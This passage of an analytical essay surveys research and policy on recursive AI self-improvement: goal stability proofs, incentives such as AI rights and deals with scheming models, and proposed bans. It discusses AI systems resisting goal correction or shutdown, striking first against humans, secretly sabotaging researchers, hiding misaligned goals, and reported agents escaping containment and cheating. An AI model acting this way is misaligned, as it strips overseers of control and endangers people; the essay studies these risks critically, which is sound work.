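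One way around the Löbian obstacle is for the parent system to reason in a stronger logic than its successor. If the parent uses a logic T plus the assumption that T is sound, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can trust only systems that use something weaker than T, so each generation can prove less than its parent, even though self-improvement is meant to make successors more capable.

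In a 2013 MIRI paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways around this obstacle. Both produce an endless sequence of agents, each able to justify switching on the next, whose reasoning power never drops below a level set at the start. Nik Weaver, who describes their result in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), also points out that a machine considering a change to its own code can't even prove that its reasoning before the change was sound. One remedy he mentions is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing some of its code.

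*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself in this way. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

Critics doubt that the obstacle matters much in practice. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about the world must still start from assumed probabilities, so its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Bukatin's *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (2024) calls MIRI's focus on the obstacle excessive because proofs about real software are never completely safe. For instance, the formal description may not match reality, or the proof checker may have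 a fault.

These criticisms seem right about present systems, whose developers accept a change because test scores go up. But testing has a limit too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate, a program that accepts or rejects proposed updates, can always reach a decision and accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current agent fails at some task, and a candidate update runs the gate on itself, then fails at the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, and making its decisions partly random doesn't help.

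A gate that decides which updates to accept can be reliable if it has a fixed testing budget and a limited list of candidates, because it can test every candidate. But it is reliable only about the test score. Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

The theorem still allows a gate to be safe by being strict. A gate that rejects every change never lets in a bad one, and the Gödel machine comes close to this by rejecting any change it can't prove is an improvement. Designers can therefore get safety by giving up improvements, but Vinge's point about competition still applies, because a rival with a looser gate will improve faster.

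### Small mistakes over many changes

The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak dropped that assumption but kept the rest of the model in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). They studied an "ε-optimiser", an imperfect agent whose initial policy has an expected total utility at most ε below the best possible, and found that its later versions can become exponentially worse.

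This happens because future losses are discounted. Suppose the agent's changes to itself leave it at step t with a policy that will lose δ from then on. Discounted to the first step, that loss is only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent is still an ε-optimiser as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss.

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 can earn at most 10. If its initial error ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that maximum, the possible loss is about 0.2 by step 30, 1.7 by step 50, and the full 10 by step 67. Making the agent ten times more accurate at the start delays the possible loss of everything by only 22 steps. Raising γ helps far more. With γ at 0.99 and an initial error that is still a thousandth of the maximum, the possible loss wouldn't reach the full amount until step 689.

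The agent counts anything 66 steps away at less than a thousandth of its value, so it treats ruining itself at that distance as a small mistake. The people around at step 67 would disagree. Developers who use discounting only to make the calculations manageable may not realise that they've built in this disregard for later harm.

Tětek and colleagues found that other imperfections don't get worse over time. An agent that always chooses the best action according to a utility function that is off by up to ε loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the example above, however long it runs. The loss is also bounded, though by different formulas, if the agent has slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a slightly wrong discount factor. An agent with a slightly wrong goal keeps pursuing it and has no reason to move further from the right one.

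Tětek and colleagues' exponential result is a worst case. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that its utility function doesn't penalise changes, and that nobody can correct it. They also require it to meet the ε standard only at the start. If it still meets the standard in the situations it later reaches, its changes reduce utility by at most ε there. Regular outside checks could therefore prevent the decline, if someone could measure the agent's performance against the original goal and had the power to intervene.

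An agent's mistakes in predicting its own future choices may be a less serious kind of error. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that continues the research on tiling agents, finds that these mistakes add to the final error but don't compound. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will tile at all.

A much cruder calculation shows how small risks build up. Suppose each change has a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, independently of the others. The chance that the goal survives n changes is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten changes, 37% after 100, and less than 0.005% after 1,000. To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 changes, the goal would need about a 99.9% chance of surviving each one.

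Bukatin concludes that the risk per change has to fall fast enough as self-improvement goes on. For example, if the first change carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays under 2% however many changes follow. It isn't obvious why the risk would fall like this. A more capable system might check its work better, but it would also make larger changes to a more complicated machine.

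Bukatin suggests introducing changes gradually. A new component could run slowly at first, or in only a few copies of the system, while some older copies stay unchanged. That gives the older copies, or people, time to notice a fault, though they would still have to recognise it in something more capable than themselves.

### Goals about goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone could fix an advanced system's goals in place, and *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) rejects the common proposals for doing so. If only some parts of a system can change, he argues, those parts will often find ways to work around the fixed ones, much as Omohundro expected. The system could also get people or other AI systems to change the fixed parts by asking, bribing or bargaining with them. Setting one AI to guard another only helps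 if the guard has the right motives. Human goals are also vague and keep changing, so an exact copy of them might not even be coherent.

He proposes giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its goals may change. One of these aims at stability. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal tells the system to change itself in such a way that

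d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c less than 1.

The change in an AI's goals over each period of length N must be at most c times the change over the previous period, where c is less than 1. If the first change has size D, the changes add up to less than D/(1 − c), so with c at 0.5 the goals never move further than 2D from where they started.

Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the system as a whole would settle down. The theorem says that if a process always brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating it leads to a single resting point. He applies it to probabilities over the system's possible states because chance events will keep disturbing its goals. He expects the goals to end up fluctuating slightly around a resting point.

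This argument falls well short of a guarantee. Goertzel says he only sketches the proofs, and he lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might be too weak compared with the system's other goals, the environment might be too chaotic, or d might not capture the differences that matter. The system might also gradually find a way around the metagoal.

The theorem also wouldn't guarantee that the system ends up with the goals its designers chose. If the process led every starting point to the same resting point, the final goals would be stable, but they wouldn't depend on the goals the system started with. The inequality above does keep the goals near their starting point, but it doesn't imply the contraction that the theorem needs, because two systems could both satisfy it and settle on different goals.

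Goertzel's other main proposal lets goals keep changing, but slowly. In one version the system must keep d(G(t+N), G(t)) no larger than some limit k. For the mathematics to work, the possible states of the system have to meet three conditions:

- **Compactness:** the states it might explore stay within a bounded region, as they might if its hardware and energy were limited.
- **Convexity:** a blend of two workable patterns of behaviour is also workable.
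- **Continuity:** a small change in goals usually leads to a small change in behaviour.

The system then searches for changes to itself that respect the limit, perhaps by simulating candidates. Schauder's theorem, a result about continuous processes, suggests that the system would approach a steady pattern. Goertzel adds that a system that has to predict its own variants this way has a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself.

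Limiting how fast goals change doesn't limit how far they can eventually move, however. After 100 periods they could be as much as 100k from where they started, which may be far enough to drop any concern for humans. Goertzel accepts some of this risk. He suggests a mixed metagoal that would allow faster change when the system's goals keep going unmet. It would also let the system set aside both kinds of restraint if they made its survival or growth seem infeasible, which is a large exception for people who want protection from it.

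In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) tries to avoid the need for a lasting goal by keeping humans roughly as intelligent as the AI. The AI would improve itself in stages. Before each new stage, it would have to devise a test of whether humans were as intelligent as itself, then find a way to raise them to that level by changing their nervous systems. No one could dominate, because no one would ever be superintelligent compared with anyone else.

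Cortese concedes that software is much easier to modify than brains, and that changing a brain too fast might disrupt a person's sense of identity. He proposes gradual uploading, which replaces the brain piece by piece with a simulation. But the more basic problem is that the AI has to keep the goal of raising human intelligence first. It can rewrite its own code without smarter humans, so this is one more goal that has to survive every rewrite. The plan also has the AI write the test and alter people's brains, which requires a lot of trust in its motives.

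### Keeping the wrong goal

All these schemes need a standard that stays fixed while the system judges a change. Koch calls this difficulty an "evaluative lock". If a system replaces its standard, either the old standard approves the replacement or another one does, and then one can ask what justifies that other standard. Any guarantee about self-modification is therefore relative to the fixed standard, which is the current utility function for the realistic agent and the axioms for the Gödel machine.

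Koch finds no uncontroversial case of a current AI system revising its own standard of evaluation. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own improvement code, uses selection criteria that people set. As long as people set the standard, they can correct it if they got it wrong, but a system that protects its own goal from change would prevent that correction.

The main objection to building goals that last is that preservation protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose developers tell an agent that manages a hospital's appointments to shorten the waiting list, and it does so by turning away the patients who need the longest treatment. If the developers want to fix its goal, a realistic agent has a reason to resist, because it judges the fix by its current goal and the fix would make the waiting list longer.

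Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad. Having the agent learn its goal from people is not enough either. If learning changes its utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, which would fix the goal before the agent had finished learning it. Ideally, an agent would protect its goal against accidental changes and still accept correction from its developers, but Tětek and colleagues described the problem of building one as far from solved.

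The other half of the objection is that the theorems are about agents with a utility function that someone can write down. A trained neural network has billions of weights, and its goal isn't written explicitly anywhere in them. The loss function used in training isn't its utility function either, because the training program applies the loss from outside, and the network may have learned habits that scored well without adopting the loss as its aim. Such a system therefore has no definite utility function to consult when it is instructed to judge every change by its current one.

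A network could still try to pass on its values, as it understands them, by writing instructions or choosing training examples for its successor, and researchers can test how much of its behaviour carries over. But neither Everitt and colleagues' theorem nor Goertzel's inequality applies until someone can identify a network's goals and measure how much two sets of goals differ.

Bukatin thinks the approach is probably hopeless for superintelligent systems, because he sees no reason why values imposed from outside would survive several drastic reorganisations. He would rather look for values that such systems would have their own reasons to keep. For example, advanced AI systems could endanger one another with risky physics experiments, so they would all have an interest in preventing such experiments. He admits that this wouldn't be enough for humans, who also need things machines can do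 without, such as the right amount of oxygen in the air.

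## Giving self-modifying systems outside reasons to benefit humans

People could also try to set up incentives so that helping humans advances a system's goals, whatever those goals are. A company that cares only about profit still pays its suppliers, because they would otherwise sue it or stop delivering. If the same approach worked on AI, developers would need to know only that a system has goals and acts sensibly to achieve them. They wouldn't have to find those goals among its billions of weights or guarantee that the goals survive repeated rewrites.

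### Why an AI might not want a stronger successor

One incentive of this kind may exist without anybody arranging it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a capable AI has as much reason to worry about a stronger successor as people have to worry about AI. Nobody knows how to make sure that a new model pursues the goals its makers intended. An AI that builds one faces the same difficulty, and if it gets the goals wrong, it has made itself a powerful rival. Omohundro expected a system to improve itself because that would serve its goal. Salib expects it to hold back because the improved version might not have that goal. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, and makes no claim about feelings.)

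An AI seems to have one advantage over human developers because it could copy its own goal into its successor. Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips. Its training probably rewarded it only for the paper clips it made itself, since rewarding it for every paper clip in the world would teach it very little. A successor with an exact copy of that reward would try to maximise its own output, so the original AI would compete for steel with every copy it made, whether it made one or a million.

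The AI could instead train its successor on the same score it was trained on. Salib answers that the AI may not care about the score, because a system can learn a goal that was only correlated with the reward in training. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, the paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same score might discover casting and value that. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would still consider the result a disaster. To pass on its actual goal, the original would have to find that goal in its own weights, which human researchers can't yet do either.

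Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to humans, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
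| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Holds back until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely see the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and learn alignment last, because easier things usually come first. The idea that a machine might turn on its makers is easy to grasp, but few people can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted in May 2024 that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People could use the pause to solve alignment themselves.

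He also finds the dangerous-looking orderings less alarming on reflection. If AI systems learned alignment before self-improvement, the most likely explanation would be that alignment is easy, and then people would probably solve it soon as well. That is reasonable, but Salib conceded in the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024) that an AI only slightly smarter than people might solve alignment faster than they do. It would then align its successors with itself, and the pause would have helped people little.

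### How strong the reluctance would be

The risk that a successor won't share its goal gives an AI a reason not to build one, but that reason may not be sufficient. Suppose the successor would achieve three times as much as the original AI if it shared the goal, and would ruin everything if it didn't. The original should build it whenever the chance of a shared goal is above one in three. If the successor would achieve ten times as much, a chance above one in ten is enough. The AI is therefore least reluctant when self-improvement offers the most, unless it is cautious enough to refuse a gamble that is favorable on average.

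An AI that expects its owner to replace it has even less to lose by building a successor, because abstaining protects its goals only if everyone else abstains too. Suppose the owner will train a new model next year whatever happens, and that model has a 5% chance of sharing the present model's goals. The present model would do better to build its own successor, even if that raised the chance only to 20%.

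Many improvements pose little risk to a system's goals. Faster chips or a better search tool, for example, don't directly alter them. A system could also make helpers that delete themselves after one task, or change itself slightly, test the result and restore a backup if something looked wrong. Bukatin favours small changes partly because a slightly altered version has no overwhelming advantage over the present one, which can still contain it. Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively low-risk upgrade, though an AI building a chip factory would be hard to miss. He adds that a much faster mind might develop different priorities. An altered version with new goals would also have no reason to restore the old ones, so something outside it would have to control the backup.

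These answers show that no upgrade is perfectly safe, but an AI that can find a long series of upgrades that are safe enough could pass human ability without taking the gamble Salib describes. That makes his predicted plateau doubtful, even if he is right about the most drastic changes.

Competition could also override this caution. Even if every AI system would rather abstain, each might improve itself for fear that the others will. Salib thinks AI systems could coordinate to avoid this more easily than people can. They might show one another their code, an AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could infer what the copy will do, and there would be few systems to coordinate at first. They might also stop people from building stronger AI by corrupting researchers' data or planting bugs in their programs. Salib suggests that AI might in this way save people from themselves, but a system that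 secretly sabotages its owners' work would be alarming for other reasons.

For now, training is a simpler obstacle, because companies want models that help with AI research and can retrain one that won't. Models already do much of this work, which suggests that the incentive Salib identified will have little effect while developers make the decisions. This doesn't refute his prediction, which concerns systems that have some choice about whether to do the work.

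Even a very reluctant AI would have no reason to do anything for humans. It would just be less likely to become unstoppable.

### Making trade worth more than conflict

In a later paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) propose an incentive that people would have to create. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can, because this would make humans safer. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

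Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want the replacement. The AI can foresee this, and it couldn't achieve any of its goals once switched off. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack could be shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack would be permanently taking away humans' power to interfere.

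| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 from peace.

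Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, since it already expects to be switched off. A promise never to switch it off would be hard to believe, because people could break it whenever it became inconvenient. The two sides couldn't enforce a peace contract either, because if one destroyed the other, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit and there might be no court to hear it.

However, courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Attacking would end the exchanges, so a side that looks far enough ahead prefers to trade.

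Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this sum and suggest that including it would, in general, just mean more exchanges. But if the discounting is steep enough, no number of exchanges will do. With a discount factor of γ per exchange, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. An AI that sees more than a 0.06% chance of deletion after each exchange would therefore never find trade worth more than attacking. With one exchange a day, the AI would have to value next year's trade at least about 80% as much as this year's. The payoffs are only illustrative, but in general trade keeps the peace with patient systems that expect to be around for a long time. Companies that replace their models every few months make that expectation less reasonable.

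Trust matters too, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome even after trade becomes valuable. By the payoffs above, if lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AI should trade unless it thinks humans are more than 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,500, believing that an attack is 33% likely is enough to make it strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up something they could have kept, which is better evidence of good intentions than a promise made under threat.

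Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich Jewish merchants even though this stifled the country's trade. They use the case to show why traders need legal protection, but it also shows that a powerful party may rob a useful one even when doing so badly hurts its own side. None of this evidence involves a trading partner that could double its abilities within a year.

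Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some of the rights that people have, but not rights to privacy, unlimited copying or self-improvement. If people expected an AI to become much stronger than they are, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AI would then have no reason to trust that its other rights would be respected. The law could also impose duties on an AI that owns property, since it would have something to lose. One duty would forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight. Others might require it to log how it uses its computing power and to share copies of its weights with regulators. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much the breach helped the AI become ungovernable, since there might be no immediate harm.

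This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes outside incentives on the grounds that self-modification can't be prevented, because the most detailed plan for such incentives includes a limit on self-modification. The limit needn't be a complete ban, and an AI that profits from trade would have a motive to obey it. But if nobody can detect or punish forbidden upgrades, the plan loses one of the main things it depends on.

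### Shared law, rival systems and private deals

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader case for relying on law in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He pointed out that people who must move to another country usually choose one based on whether they can prosper there without fear of theft or violence, rather than on its residents' values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way, because what robots want doesn't matter much if they get it through voluntary exchange.

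He expected robots to eventually become vastly more capable than people. Humans would then resemble retirees who have few skills to sell and live on what they own. Humans' safety would depend on robots using the same laws with humans as with each other. A robot that valued its own property rights might hesitate to take a human's property, because doing so would weaken the laws that protect its own.

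Salib and Goldstein offer some support for this by noting that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which have no vote. But legal systems have also protected one group while excluding another. Slaveholders enforced contracts with one another reliably enough, and the law that protected their property helped keep other people enslaved. Robots could likewise keep strict property law among themselves without extending it to humans. Hanson's proposal needs a reason why robots would find it difficult or disadvantageous to exclude them.

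Bukatin suggests that self-improving AIs could have a selfish reason to protect humans, because no such AI can be sure how powerful it will be compared with others in future. An AI that is among the strongest today may be among the weakest after its rivals' next upgrade, so it benefits from an order that protects every individual's rights. This argument depends on power being spread among many long-lived systems, since a system confident of staying ahead wouldn't need that protection. It also doesn't fit humans very well. AI systems might be unsure which of them will be weak next year but quite sure that none of them will be human, which would give them a reason to protect weak AIs but not humans.

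In a 2023 article for Wired, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed that AI systems hold one another accountable. Societies restrain powerful people largely by letting rivals expose them, as opposing lawyers and competing companies do. Brin wanted the same rivalry among AI systems. Each would need a lasting identity that others could verify, tied to specific hardware, so that it had a reputation to protect. People and other AI systems could refuse to do business with any system without a verified identity.

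Self-modification makes such an identity hard to maintain. If a system commits fraud and then builds a successor, the registry has to decide whether the successor inherits the blame. If it doesn't, a system could escape its record by replacing itself. Copies are also a problem because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. A thousand registered copies of one model would then have no reason to report each other, though they would look like a thousand separate watchdogs.

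Developers could also make private deals with a system before any law changes. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers an AI that has goals its developers would reject but is too weak to take over. It can expect them to replace it, perhaps with a model that doesn't share its goals. It might therefore accept a modest payment for revealing its misalignment or doing honest work on safety. The developers could pay later, once they could hand over resources safely. The AI would then have a reason to want humans to stay in control, since otherwise nobody would pay it.

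It is hard to make the offer believable. Developers control almost everything a model sees and often test it with invented situations, so a real offer looks much like another test. No court would currently enforce the deal, and developers might struggle to tell whether the AI had revealed everything. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tried a small version in 2025, offering Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus compensation for objecting openly to its training. A company that wants AIs to take its offers seriously will have to honor its small offers and probably stop making fake ones.

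### When the system outgrows its partners

Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10 to a system, and seizing control is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p on average, so the system cooperates while p is below 10%. If a few rounds of self-improvement raise p from 2% to 30%, the average value of an attempt rises from 2 to 30. The system then no longer has a reason to cooperate, even though its goals and the terms of trade haven't changed.

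The main objection to relying on outside incentives is that self-improvement can take away other people's power to enforce them. Good behaviour beforehand is also weak evidence of good behaviour later, because a system that has a 2% chance of escaping enforcement today but expects a 30% chance next year has a strong reason to trade honestly, save its earnings and wait.

Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. They expect rights to matter only for moderately powerful systems, which can threaten humans but would still face a real risk in a conflict. If the first systems considered for rights are already more powerful than that, they write, "We are dead either way." Rights could also help a moderately powerful system buy the computing power it needs to become unbeatable. They reply that such a system would attack sooner without rights, so in their model rights can only postpone a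 conflict. But a postponed conflict could be much worse, because a stronger system might kill everyone, while people might have survived an earlier attack and learned from it.

Changing the numbers in the example shows what would make cooperation last longer:

| Assumption | The system cooperates while p is below |
|---|---|
| Trade is worth 10, seizing control 100, failure 0 | 10% |
| Conflict destroys a fifth of the prize | 12.5% |
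| A failed attempt costs the system 20 | 25% |
| Trade is worth 50 | 50% |
| Trade is worth 100 | 100% |

Penalties and wartime damage raise the threshold, but a system that becomes certain of winning with little loss to itself will still pass it. The last row is the only one where cooperation remains the better choice however strong the system becomes, because trade there is worth as much as everything the system could take.

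Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs will keep the peace largely because war is destructive. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. Peace can also be better for both sides when their power is very unequal, though humans may get little from it. If the AI had a 95% chance of victory, it could expect 76% from war and humans could expect 4%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that left humans with between 4% and 24%.

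For this reply to work, humans must be able to damage something the system needs, but they don't have to be useful to it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could preserve that ability by building an emergency off-switch, which would deter the system even if it worked only some of the time. Another option is a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose. That would hurt an AI more than it hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. But it wouldn't deter a system that had its own well-guarded chip factories. An accident or a false alarm could also set it off.

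Proponents also argue that trade could remain valuable after AI surpasses people at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage. An AI that is short of chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because it has more valuable uses for its computing time.

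An AI's outside reason to benefit humans depends on humans keeping something it needs and not consuming its scarcest resource. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the scarcest resource, an AI would have an incentive to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. They hope that a very capable AI would solve the shortage, for instance by making fusion power work.

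Comparative advantage also doesn't show that an AI would gain more from trading with humans than from taking their land, power stations and factories, which is the comparison the AI would make. It explains only why the AI might gain something from trade. An AI that could seize the factories might also build specialized machines to maintain its servers more cheaply than people could.

Using other AI systems as enforcers avoids relying on human strength. If many systems improve at about the same rate, each still faces rivals that could defeat it, so its chance of seizing control stays low even when humans are far less capable. Humans wouldn't need to keep anything the systems wanted, as long as the enforcers had their own reason to protect humans.

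The enforcers might instead agree to divide up what humans own. Salib suggests that AI systems could coordinate unusually well, which is reassuring if they are agreeing not to build stronger successors but also makes a conspiracy against humans more likely. One system might also improve so fast that the others could no longer stop it. Developers could guard against a conspiracy by building some of the enforcers to care about humans for their own sake. Those enforcers would have to keep improving to match their rivals, so their concern for humans would have to survive the changes.

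## The case for restraint: banning or slowing self-improvement

People who favour restraint think it reckless to rely on shaping self-modifying systems before anyone knows how to check that the shaping will last. Some want to ban self-improvement or halt the most advanced AI work, and others want to slow it down.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* points out that someone who fears a machine that will seize the world can try to build a kinder machine that seizes it first, or try to stop anyone from building such a machine. For a long time, people worried about extinction from AI dismissed the second approach, although it was the more obvious one.

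### Only one attempt

Nobody can yet read a model's goals in its weights, so developers have to judge it by its behaviour. A model with the wrong goals might behave well in tests because it expects more freedom afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, described several recent failures in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026. Agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. In the best-known case, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

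Such faults may be harder to catch once AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic warned in June that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next, growing more frequent but less understood until people lose control. It added that people might be unable to build tools to detect this.

When engineers don't know whether a design will work, they usually proceed by trial and error. Suppose each new rocket has a 50% chance of working, even if the engineers learn nothing from earlier crashes. If they can build five, they have a 97% chance of seeing at least one fly. If the first crash would kill everyone, their chance is only 50%. Supporters of a ban think self-improving AI resembles the second case, because a system with the wrong goals and superhuman abilities would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

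Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, make this argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can study an AI safely only while it is too weak to take over, but their methods have to work on one that is strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach to repair after launch. Like Salib, they expect training to produce goals that only resemble the intended ones. They draw an analogy to natural selection, which favoured humans who had many descendants, yet humans invented contraception.

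The best reason to doubt this argument is that some failures are small enough to learn from. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and researchers learned from it. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, each one is a fairly realistic test of the next, and there may never be a moment when everything depends on an untried method. But this supports gradual development more than it supports self-improvement, which would leave people less time to examine each step. Someone who trusts trial and error therefore has a particular reason to object to recursive self-improvement, even if they welcome AI progress at a human pace.

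### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once wanted to build self-improving AI himself, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) to bring it about sooner. At first he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He gave up that assumption over the next few years, because a system can be very good at achieving a goal even if the goal is bad. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he was already trying to design a goal system that would stay friendly to humans while it rewrote itself, which is essentially the shaping strategy. He worked on that strategy for about two decades, including with Herreshoff on the Löbian obstacle.

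By 2022 he had concluded that it was failing. His essay *AGI Ruin*, published that year, argued that alignment would have to work on the first critical try, with little time before a rival built a dangerous system anyway. The theory was far from ready, and it was hard to apply to the huge trained networks that had meanwhile driven progress in AI. Training also gave developers no reliable way to choose a network's goals. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI announced in 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time.

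Yudkowsky left open the possibility that shaping could work. In *AGI Ruin*, he guessed that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. A halt would give people time to discover those ideas. He and Soares suggest that humans with enhanced intelligence might be able to do so, an idea similar to Vinge's.

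His change of view deserves some weight because he had strong reasons to want the original plan to work. It is weaker evidence about today's models, because much of what disappointed him was an attempt to design a mind from mathematical principles. Researchers who study trained networks directly may do better, though he expects they won't.

### What different bans would forbid

Bengio's proposal is much narrower than a general halt. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that he wants to prohibit fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently develop more capable successors and may escape meaningful human oversight. This is close to what Ball calls strong recursion. Companies could still use AI to write code and run experiments, as long as people stayed in charge. OpenAI and Anthropic both deny that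 full autonomy has arrived, so the ban would not yet take anything away from them. That is a good argument for passing it soon, since companies will fight harder to keep a capability they already have.

Bengio compares the problem to nuclear weapons. In The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, he calls for treaties, institutions and democratic safeguards, and insists that all companies must comply. He thinks governments may act as fast as they did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*. But governments closed schools and borders only once people were dying, and waiting for similar proof would be dangerous if the first serious AI failure is irreversible. The same article cites a letter from 42 fellows and foreign members of the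 Royal Society, who warned that by the time the public sees the scale of the problem, it may be too late to intervene.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants to restrict current practice as well. Its policy director gave its position in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). He repeated UN human rights chief Volker Türk's request that countries press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. In the meantime, he wrote, countries should invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States. Brakel also opposed any new law that would shield the companies from liability.

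Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed an October 2025 open letter asking for a prohibition on superintelligence itself. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatories at the time. The ban would end only with broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. This condition is demanding, but it specifies whose agreement would count, whereas "until research has made it safe" does not specify who decides. A company that wanted to resume would have an obvious interest in deciding for itself.

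Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest. They want an immediate international halt to the development of more capable AI, with the world's advanced chips under supervision. The halt would last until people understood how to build superintelligence safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares think could take decades.

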